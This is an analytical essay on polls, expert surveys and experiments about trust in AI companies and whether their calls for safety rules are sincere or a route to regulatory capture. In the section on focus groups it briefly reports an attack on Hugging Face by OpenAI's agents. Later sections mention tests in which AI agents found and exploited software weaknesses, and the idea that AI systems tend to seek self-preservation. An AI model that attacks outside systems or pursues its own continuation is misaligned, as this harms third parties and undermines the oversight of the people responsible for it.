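Americans want the government to deal with AI but doubt that it will do so well. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Yet few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*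 (2026) reported that two-thirds of adults expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use.

People who want the government to control AI probably also think it has the right to, but none of these polls measured whether they would accept a particular rule from a regulator they distrusted.

### Distrust of companies and the demand for rules

Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September shows that distrust of AI companies and support for rules can go together. In the poll, 74% had "not so much" trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all, and 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The two figures add up to 160%, so at least 60% of respondents must have given both answers.

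One explanation is that rules substitute for trust. Customers are more likely to want a building inspector to visit if they distrust the builder. Zhang and Dafoe cite earlier research in which people who distrusted others in general were more likely to support government regulation, even where they thought the government was corrupt. A follow-up study suggested that support depends on whether people trust the government more than they trust major companies. On this view, a regulator needs only to seem more trustworthy than the industry, and public trust in the industry is currently low.

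Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% agreed.

Public support for regulating or slowing AI depends on how the question is worded. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks over minimal regulation to promote innovation, far below Quinnipiac's 86%. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a similar gap. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can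 be evaluated", and 77% said yes to one or the other. About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had asked about stopping or slowing without mentioning safety, and 55% said yes.

Britain shows a similar combination of distrust and demand for rules. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important (Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*). The survey also found a worry close to regulatory capture, with 84% concerned that the government would favour technology companies over ordinary people when regulating AI (Global Government Forum).

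At least a third of the British respondents must therefore have been concerned about favouritism without saying that they distrusted the companies. A poll that measures only general distrust will miss many people who fear capture. Still, these respondents may have been concerned about favouritism without believing that it was happening. They may also have been worried about missing rules rather than rules that protect incumbents. Hersey (2025) notes in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the technology minister had effectively dismissed a general AI bill the day before the institute released its results.

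Britons also say they support the kind of rule that critics most often call a barrier to competition. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which 71% supported a licensing regime. ControlAI campaigns for such rules, and respondents unfamiliar with the argument that licences keep newcomers out might have answered differently if they had heard it.

### Two kinds of distrust

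Quinnipiac also found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. By the same arithmetic, at least 47% distrusted the leaders of AI companies but were concerned about this danger, which several of those leaders warn about.

People can distrust AI companies without thinking the danger is invented. Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage, but others may think that companies play it down, or that they know about it and carry on anyway. All of them would tell a pollster that they don't trust AI companies, but only those who think the danger is exaggerated have a reason to oppose safety rules.

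People's spoken answers suggest that worry about recklessness is common. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud in March and April. A 75-year-old woman in New Jersey called AI companies "self-serving" and feared they would take shortcuts with safety to make a profit. A 62-year-old woman in Ohio said she thought better of Anthropic after hearing that it had refused the White House's demands. She seems to have found the refusal credible because it carried risks for the company. Slingshot, a political consultancy, chose which answers to publish, so they illustrate opinions without showing how common each one is. The survey also found that most respondents knew too little about individual AI companies to tell them apart, so many had probably never heard of the quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic.

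### Trust, perceived risk and slowing AI down

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 to examine how these attitudes are related. They combined answers to related questions into scores. The score for trust in companies, for example, covered whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought AI's creators could control it, and whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits. Another score measured support for campaigns and regulation that would slow AI development.

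The researchers then compared people who were similar in age, sex, income, politics and other respects, and who differed in only one kind of trust. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. When trust in government was one standard deviation higher, support for slowing AI was 0.23 standard deviations higher. Support was 0.27 standard deviations lower when trust in companies was higher by the same amount, and 0.37 lower when trust in AI technology was.

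Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. When the researchers added it to the comparison, support for slowing AI was 0.49 higher among people one standard deviation more worried about it, and the figures for trust in government, companies and technology shrank to 0.16, −0.14 and −0.18. The results for banning the most advanced AI were similar, except that trust in companies no longer made a clear difference after the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

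The finding about government is easy to misread. Without any adjustment, people who scored higher on trust in government were no keener to slow AI than anyone else, and the correlation was about −0.05. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things have no linear relationship.) People who trusted the government with AI also tended to trust the companies, with a correlation of 0.50, and the technology, with a correlation of 0.39. Both of those went with less support for slowing down. Leaving aside age, income and the other personal details, the figures fit together like this:

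0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) ≈ −0.05

Trust in government is linked to more support for slowing AI, but trust in the industry is linked to less, by almost exactly the same amount. A campaign that raised both kinds of trust equally might therefore not increase support at all, even if these links were causal.

The government score also leaves out much of the concern that the rules serve other interests. Two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which concerns ability more than honesty. Someone who thought companies had captured the regulator could still answer yes. When the researchers used only the question directly about trust in governments, the figure fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

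Survey respondents with less trust in companies saw more risk from AI, with a correlation of −0.39. This is partly because of how the researchers built the score, since anyone who thinks companies can't control AI is likely to find it risky. But if most distrust had come from people who thought companies were making up the danger, the correlation should have been positive.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

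In the summer of 2026, a communications research firm found a more direct comparison by accident while looking for a message that would persuade people to support AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to arguments about AI.

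In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard a script saying that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, more details emerged about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The firm running the research replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants had not heard about. The firm reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw warnings about the risks as fearmongering.

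This is what one would expect if people were discounting warnings from speakers who had something to gain. A listener can be alarmed by the attack without believing that Altman is sincere, and the incident, if anything, embarrassed his company.

But there are other explanations. A story about a real attack is more vivid than a prediction, so it might have persuaded people better even if the prediction had come from someone with nothing to gain. Conservatives may have disliked the particular men, or been less worried about AI to begin with. Between rounds, the firm also changed the script to say that AI is dehumanising instead of that it makes people dumber, and to acknowledge that the risks sounded like science fiction. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

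Focus groups are also too small to represent the public, and the firm had a campaigning purpose. It did test a script for the optimists, but describes it as full of weak arguments, so the groups may not have heard a strong case for optimism. A fairer test would have given similar groups the same prediction from an AI executive, a university scientist and a critic of the industry.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives who distrusted bureaucracy accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals in the second round expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Perhaps people can judge a concrete rule, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, without first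 deciding whether its backers are honest.

### The question pollsters have not asked

No published poll appears to have asked the public directly whether AI companies' warnings about danger are sincere or self-serving. Writers who cite polls to show that people see safety rules as a pretext are therefore inferring this from general distrust.

In the closest American question, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May whether AI companies were encouraging people to use AI for each of four purposes. Some 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and the same share to replacing human workers, but 71% said yes to making scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have believed that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress.

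People could answer yes to every purpose, so the question avoids the fault that McClure found in studies that made people choose between two causes. The answers show that many people don't treat selfish and public-spirited motives as alternatives. However, the question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Somebody might think that a company advertises its products to gain power but warns about them because it is afraid.

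The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and the average was 3.19, which means "no" beat "yes" by 27 percentage points. But the question is about priorities, so it doesn't directly measure whether people think companies are sincere about the dangers. A company could honestly believe that its product is dangerous and still put profit first, which is roughly what Karpf says about Amodei.

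Pollsters could design a better poll by describing a real rule, naming the companies that support it, and asking separately whether the danger it addresses is real, whether the companies believe it is, and whether the rule would hurt their competitors. They could then ask whether respondents support the rule and whether they would still want companies to obey it if they thought its backers were insincere. The answers would show how many people treat these separate claims as one.

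### Why a correlation is not enough

Even a perfect survey question could show at most that people who think a safety rule is a pretext also tend to distrust the regulator. The suspicion may have caused the distrust, or they may have already distrusted the regulator and so been ready to believe the worst about its rules.

A third factor, such as general distrust of institutions, could also cause both suspicion of a rule and distrust of its regulator. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half distrust institutions in general. In that half, 80% suspect the rule and 80% distrust the regulator, but neither opinion affects the other. In the trusting half, both figures are 20%. Of the 500 people who suspect the rule, 340 distrust the regulator, or 68%. Of the 500 who don't suspect it, 160 do, or 32%. A pollster would see a gap of 36 percentage points, although suspicion had no effect on anyone's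 trust.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar backgrounds, as Bullock and colleagues did, but only for characteristics they have measured. Bullock and colleagues say their data cannot establish causes. Politics is especially hard to account for because it can affect worry about AI and support for rules differently. NatCen, a British social research organisation, cites American evidence that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it.

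Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Accusations of pretext were in the news between the two surveys, but the decline may have had other causes. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same year, so they may have lost trust because they feared for their careers. The question also covers all businesses that use AI, most of which have never proposed a safety rule.

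A survey that questioned the same people before and after a prominent accusation would at least show which opinion changed first. The study of Scottish meat consumers during the BSE crisis happened to include a before-and-after comparison. But people who follow the news closely enough to hear an accusation may still differ from those who miss it, and will usually hear the company's reply as well.

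## What AI researchers and policy experts think of the rules and their backers

Many people know too little about AI companies to tell them apart. AI researchers and policy experts know the companies much better, and some have worked for them. This helps them judge what the companies want from the law, but those who rely on a company for money or computing power could lose that support if they criticise it.

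Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when the United States had almost no AI law. The interviewees were mostly American academics, congressional staff and think-tank employees, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, and ten named "academic capture", or influence over the researchers officials consult. One former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details because they know more about them, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

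Most of these experts feared that such influence would lead to weak, lopsided or missing rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they were not trying to keep competitors out. That reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's revenue growth shows. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about frontier models, but not about the smaller companies that adapt them.

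The former staffer was more suspicious and thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would have little to change while their competitors would have to catch up. Karpf made much the same complaint about Amodei's proposals two years later. Still, most interviewees did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

### Counting capture in the news

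Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed, and think policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. They based their 27 mechanisms of capture on ten months of weekly discussions about the news and on research into industries such as tobacco and oil. Two members of the team then read each of 100 articles separately and marked every mechanism they found. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one of the same in another 44, and none of the same in the other 35.

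The two readers then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. Discussion corrects oversights, but the readers disagreed so much at first that another team might well have counted more or fewer than 249 instances in the same articles.

The results also depend heavily on where the articles came from. The team drew 25 articles from a private forum where researchers shared news and 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Researchers who worry about corporate influence presumably share stories about lobbying, whereas Reuters was often covering public events. News in general is biased toward public events, since a reporter can easily quote a minister's speech but may never hear about a private dinner.

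The Reuters articles came from three periods around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, so they don't cover Altman's request for licences in May 2023 or Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The argument about safety rules and competition was most heated at those times.

Within those limits, the team found 11 recurring arguments that companies or officials used to justify capture, including complaints about red tape, appeals to the national interest and promises of self-regulation. All of them favour looser rules or less government. None resembles the argument Sacks accused Anthropic of making, in which a company exaggerates a danger to obtain stricter rules. However, the team was looking mainly for ways that companies weaken oversight, so it may have been less likely to notice attempts to strengthen it.

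Neither study shows how many experts suspect regulatory capture, because Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, and Birhane and colleagues studied newspapers.

### Whom researchers trust

The most direct figures on trust are old. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

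Researchers trusted scientific organisations most, giving them scores above 2. They gave the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while the American public had given the United Nations 1.06 in Zhang and Dafoe's survey the year before. Researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much less in Facebook. They gave low scores to the American and Chinese governments and lower ones to the military. Researchers working in the United States gave its armed forces 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56.

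If these attitudes have lasted, many researchers will be uneasy about the 2026 American framework, which gives a leading role to the National Security Agency, part of the defence department. But in 2019 ChatGPT did not exist and the leading developers were not asking for licences, so the scores cannot show how later accusations of pretext affected trust.

More recent surveys have larger samples but provide less evidence about trust. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, that compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were more optimistic about AI but shared the public's desire for more regulation.

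In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people around the world who had published AI papers. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Neither answer measures trust exactly, since a researcher could think Google is honest and still want it to have less influence. Most respondents worked in universities, which compete with companies for staff and computing power, so they had an interest of their own in the question.

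The survey also asked what one thing worried researchers most about AI. In response, 3.9% mentioned the concentration of power, 3.2% the pursuit of profit and 2.1% the conduct of technology companies. An answer could fall into more than one category, so at most 9.2% mentioned any of the three. Many researchers evidently object to the industry's influence without considering it the biggest problem with AI.

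### Whether researchers think the danger is exaggerated

Only 3.4% of the UCL respondents said their main worry was existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues use this finding to challenge the prominence of such risks in the media and in policy. The team wrote in its 2025 report on the same survey that researchers' varied opinions were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

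Researchers could name only one main worry, so the figure does not mean that 97% of them dismiss the danger. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6%. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values, which is close to what many people who warn of catastrophe fear.

Researchers gave a very different impression when asked how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and asked for probabilities that nobody can really know. That criticism is fair, but asking people for their single main worry errs the other way, because it leaves out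 any danger they rank second.

Both sides could cite some of the same respondents in Field's own survey. He emailed 1,090 researchers, engineers and graduate students, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. A researcher who thinks that executives exaggerate a danger may still want people to work on it, and perhaps to regulate it.

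Field also asked respondents where they worked. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The industry figure comes from only about 18 people, but the UCL survey similarly found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. If companies invented the danger to gain an advantage, they have not convinced most of the industry's staff. However, few of those respondents are likely to have worked for the handful of frontier developers, and critics accuse the leaders of those companies.

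Researchers' doubts about the danger of AI seem to be mostly technical. Field based his questions on 42 interviews with AI experts, from a series that the researcher Vael Gates began in 2022. He used a language model to find the main objections in the interviews and turned them into nine statements, such as that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. None of the statements is about companies' motives. But Gates began the interviews before chief executives were publicly asking for regulation, so motives may have become more important since.

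### Money, computers and attention

Researchers who distrust the companies often cite the companies' power over research. Companies fund university laboratories, and academics who want to study large models often need a company's computers. One UCL respondent complained that "Only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips that run AI. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this arrangement can produce research useful to whoever owns the computers.

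The former congressional staffer pointed out that a company can support researchers who already agree with it instead of paying others to change their minds. A researcher may therefore be sincere and still owe her prominence to a company's help, so her sincerity does not show that the debate is fair.

Critics of the industry can also have ties to it. An AI ethics researcher described asking a group of people at a conference who were "very critical of corporate influence" how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

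Birhane and colleagues add that companies sponsor doctoral students and pay high salaries to academics who still publish under their university's name. Companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of AI, including the two that published the papers by Wei and Birhane. Sponsorship has not kept criticism out of these conferences, but it might still affect less visible choices, such as which projects a young researcher thinks are worth starting.

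A second complaint is that safety rules could harm open research. Most of the UCL respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, although the survey did not define the term. Support for openness may have limits. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model, and 59% supported reviewing work that might do harm before it is published.

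Openness can also serve a company's interests. A European think-tank researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for such an exemption after joining the AI company Mistral, which stood to benefit. Academics who defend open models may only want to study them, but lawmakers will hear almost the same arguments from them as from companies.

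Other researchers object that talk of distant catastrophe takes attention away from harm that AI is already doing. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI destroying humanity. The ethics researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that a focus on generated text and images led people to ignore police, military and surveillance uses. Even sincere warnings could distract people in this way, but it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

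### How safety researchers reply

Field, who did his study on an AI safety fellowship, suggests that many sceptics do not know the research. For example, 63% of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated.

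Familiarity is only weakly linked to opinion, with a correlation of −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. People who already fear AI are also more likely to read about such ideas. Field had his respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading can't match knowledge of a subject, but the result gives little support to the hope that better information would settle the argument.

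A stronger reply is that researchers wanted more work on safety before any company was lobbying for safety laws, so a company campaign that began in 2023 cannot have created this concern. In 2019, 68% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Part of the increase may come from a change in the definition of AI safety, which in 2019 included making systems more robust and trustworthy. Those who agreed did not necessarily fear extinction.

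Some safety advocates, including the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026, accept the accusation that companies have too much influence but draw the opposite conclusion to Sacks. They see a company's commercial interest as a reason to bind it by law, even if the company is also asking for regulation.

Other writers share this suspicion and want the government to do less. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public may expose it to a subtler, longer-lasting danger, because they will turn to the dominant companies for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also expects pressure from people whose jobs AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health workers, who could use a safety regulator to protect themselves from AI competition.

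The disagreement is partly about whether companies have more power with a regulator or without one. An unregulated developer decides for itself how much risk to take, while a regulated one might gain influence over an agency that can also restrict its rivals. The arguments that Birhane and colleagues collected suggest that AI companies have mostly expected to do better with fewer rules. That expectation could change once an agency exists, as Olney predicted it would for the railroads.

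Wei and colleagues propose reducing the industry's influence without giving up on regulation, through measures such as independent research funding, public computing facilities and more technical experts in government. These measures would also make companies' warnings easier to check, because a university that could test a frontier model on its own computers would not have to rely on the developer's account of the danger.

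### Employees who asked for a way to slow down

In late July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

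A statement signed by employees of the world's biggest AI companies says only that society "may need the option to buy time", so someone could sign it while hoping that nobody would ever use the option. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further, reporting that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down. Some do want that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

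The statement does not propose a law, a threshold or an exemption, so nobody can tell from it which companies would gain. The signatories say they want outside help because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Gao made the same point about individual companies. This reasoning is close to the case for binding law, because it assumes that good intentions will not be enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

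The signatories know things that other researchers don't, since many of them work with models before release. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Outsiders cannot check that reaction, but they can more easily check the tests cited by Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

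Their stake in the outcome is harder to assess. An employee whose wealth depends on the company's growth could lose money if progress slowed. But an agreement among the leading companies could spare those companies an expensive race and protect their position, and support from people at several rivals doesn't rule that out.

Signing did not necessarily take courage either, since the signatories included Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI and Meta as well as junior staff. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, which is a much weaker signal than defying him would have been. Colleagues also read the same internal reports and talk to one another, so the 1,171 signatures represent far fewer than 1,171 independent judgements.

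O'Donovan and colleagues would probably give people's stake in a technology more weight than their knowledge of it. They argue that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial interest in it. They also cite sociological research predicting that those closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. The statement partly fits that prediction, because its signatories say it is hard to know how much automation will speed up progress.

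Their survey gives some idea of how other researchers might react. University and company researchers were about equally likely to agree that computer scientists are the best people to understand AI's risks, yet a majority of all respondents thought the industry had too much say over research priorities. Researchers who hold both opinions could believe what the signatories say about the models and still not want them to decide how to respond. But these answers date from 2024, two years before the statement and the attack on Hugging Face.

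The number of signatures cannot show how common the signatories' view is, even inside the companies, because the statement does not give the number of employees who could have signed. The 1,171 signatories would be about 12% of them if 10,000 employees were eligible, but about 2% if 50,000 were. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the statement. The UCL survey covered the whole field, but few of its respondents had seen the newest models.

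## Experiments on suspected motives and support for rules

Unlike a poll or a list of signatures, an experiment can show whether suspicion of a rule's backers makes people oppose the rule. A researcher describes the same rule to two randomly assigned groups and tells only one of them that the backers expect to profit. Random assignment tends to make the groups equally cynical and equally worried about AI beforehand, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what the researcher told them.

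Much of this evidence is about carbon storage and drug trials, where people have suspected companies' motives for longer than in AI.

### Claiming public spirit or admitting self-interest

Carbon capture and storage means catching the carbon dioxide from power plants and burying it, for instance in empty gas fields. In the Netherlands, both industrial companies and environmental groups helped develop it, which let the psychologist Terwel (2009) compare how people reacted to similar proposals from each in *Origins and consequences of public trust*. He first asked 264 Dutch adults about one organisation each, randomly assigned to be either a company or an environmental group. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.02 for the environmental groups and 4.27 for the companies, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

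Participants thought the environmental groups and the companies were equally competent, but believed that the groups acted mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves. Once Terwel took these beliefs into account, the gap in trust disappeared. This result fits the view of Mayer and colleagues that people can doubt an organisation's benevolence while respecting its ability. It doesn't prove that the suspected motives caused the distrust, since people may credit an organisation they already trust with good motives.

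Terwel therefore varied what the organisations said. He randomly assigned 78 students to read an excerpt from a report in favour of carbon storage, attributed to either environmental groups or industrial companies. The excerpt gave either an environmental argument (the new plants would cause less acidification) or an economic one (Dutch exports would grow). Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched the motive people expected the organisations to have and 3.55 when it didn't. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the match made no difference. Students also rated the organisations as more honest when the argument matched (4.13 versus 3.45).

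In a third study, 51 students read a report in which industrial companies gave two environmental arguments, two economic arguments or one of each. Companies that gave only environmental arguments scored 2.84 for trust, a point less than those that gave only economic ones. Those that gave both scored 4.10.

It would be easy to read this as a reward for confessing to selfishness, but the economic argument in the second study was that carbon storage would help the Dutch economy. A company can say that without admitting anything about its own profits. (Companies and environmental groups in the carbon storage programme also helped to pay for Terwel's research, so a reader who discounts all industry-funded work would have to discount this too.)

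De Vries and colleagues (2015) tested a blunter admission in *Sustainability or profitability?*. In three experiments, participants read that an invented oil company was investing in carbon capture, either "because of the natural environment" or "because of the profit". They rated how far the company was greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it was. Suspicion was 0.98 to 1.43 standard deviations higher when the company gave the environmental reason. In the first experiment, a company that gave no reason also aroused more suspicion than one that admitted the profit motive.

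Those effects are very large, but the three experiments had only 57, 46 and 54 participants, after the researchers dropped 37 others for failing control questions. Dropping people after random assignment may make the groups less alike if one version of the text was easier to misread.

Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway and published their plan in advance. Their 516 participants were mostly business students and people the students knew. Each was randomly assigned to read about an oil company or a construction company that gave an environmental motive, a profit motive or both.

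About 175 people read the two versions that matched the original experiment, and the effect did not reappear. Suspicion was 0.09 standard deviations lower when the oil company claimed to care about the environment. Allowing for chance, the claim could still have raised suspicion by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, far less than the Dutch team had found.

Løhre and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Carbon storage was controversial in the Netherlands when de Vries's team collected its data in 2010, and Norwegians may think better of oil companies. The Norwegian team also reworded two of the three questions about greenwashing. But the original effect may have been a fluke or an exaggeration, because a very small experiment produces a convincing result only when the measured difference happens to be large.

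The Norwegians also rated how much they liked the oil company. The table compares their answers about it with the trust scores from Terwel's third study. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Reason the company gave | Trust (Terwel) | Suspected greenwashing (Løhre and colleagues) | Liking (Løhre and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 2.84 | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Economy or profit only | 3.84 | 4.41 | 4.12 |
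| Both | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.50 |

A company that gave both public spirit and profit as its reasons did about as well as the best alternative on every measure. The Dutch evidence suggests that a company does badly if it claims only public spirit, while in Norway it did worse if it mentioned only profit. So an AI company that expects to gain from a safety rule probably loses little by saying so if it also explains what the rule would do for the public. Philip Morris did something like this when it gave a business reason for wanting tobacco regulation.

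This may not work for a company with a reputation for good deeds. Løhre and colleagues mention Makov and Newman (2016), who found that people rated an environmental initiative lower if it also benefited the company. Makov and Newman used relatively green companies, such as the clothing brand Patagonia. People who have heard of an AI developer known for its caution may see it as more like Patagonia than an oil company.

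A company that made up a danger could admit to self-interest as easily as an honest competitor, even copying the competitor's statement word for word, so people who trust a company more for this candour may be making a mistake.

### Speakers who argue against their own side

A speaker can also gain credibility by saying something listeners don't expect. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested this with a story about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its methods quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of quick change.

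Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, explains that the researchers varied what people knew about the lawyer. In some versions he had previously worked with environmental or industrial interests. In others, people learned whether his audience consisted of the company's workers or of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. His speech was more persuasive when his background or his audience would have led people to expect the opposite. (Wood's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.)

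When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts. When he was addressing environmentalists, they thought he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear. They found him less persuasive in both cases.

A charge of pretext accuses a company of saying what suits it rather than what it believes. Disproving the charge might not make the company's warnings fully persuasive, because people could still think that someone who has spent ten years studying AI catastrophes overestimates their likelihood. Opponents of a safety rule can therefore weaken a warning without accusing anyone of lying.

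The experiment also suggests how an accusation could work without proof. People who assume that companies oppose regulation should be impressed when one asks for it, as Altman did in 2023. But once they have heard that large companies use rules to keep out competitors, they would expect the same request.

The participants had no strong opinion about the river beforehand. Wood suspected that listeners who strongly disagreed with a speaker would think him biased even if he argued against his own side. She also cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who took the expected side was slightly less credible than one whose background was unknown, but just as persuasive. A company may therefore lose little influence by taking the position people expect of it.

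### Doctors and drug companies

A doctor reading about a drug trial funded by a company that wants to sell the drug is in much the same position as an official reading an AI company's safety report. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read summaries of three trials of invented drugs, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the government's National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding.

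According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. But they had less confidence in a trial if a drug company had paid for it, even if the trial was large and well designed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding.

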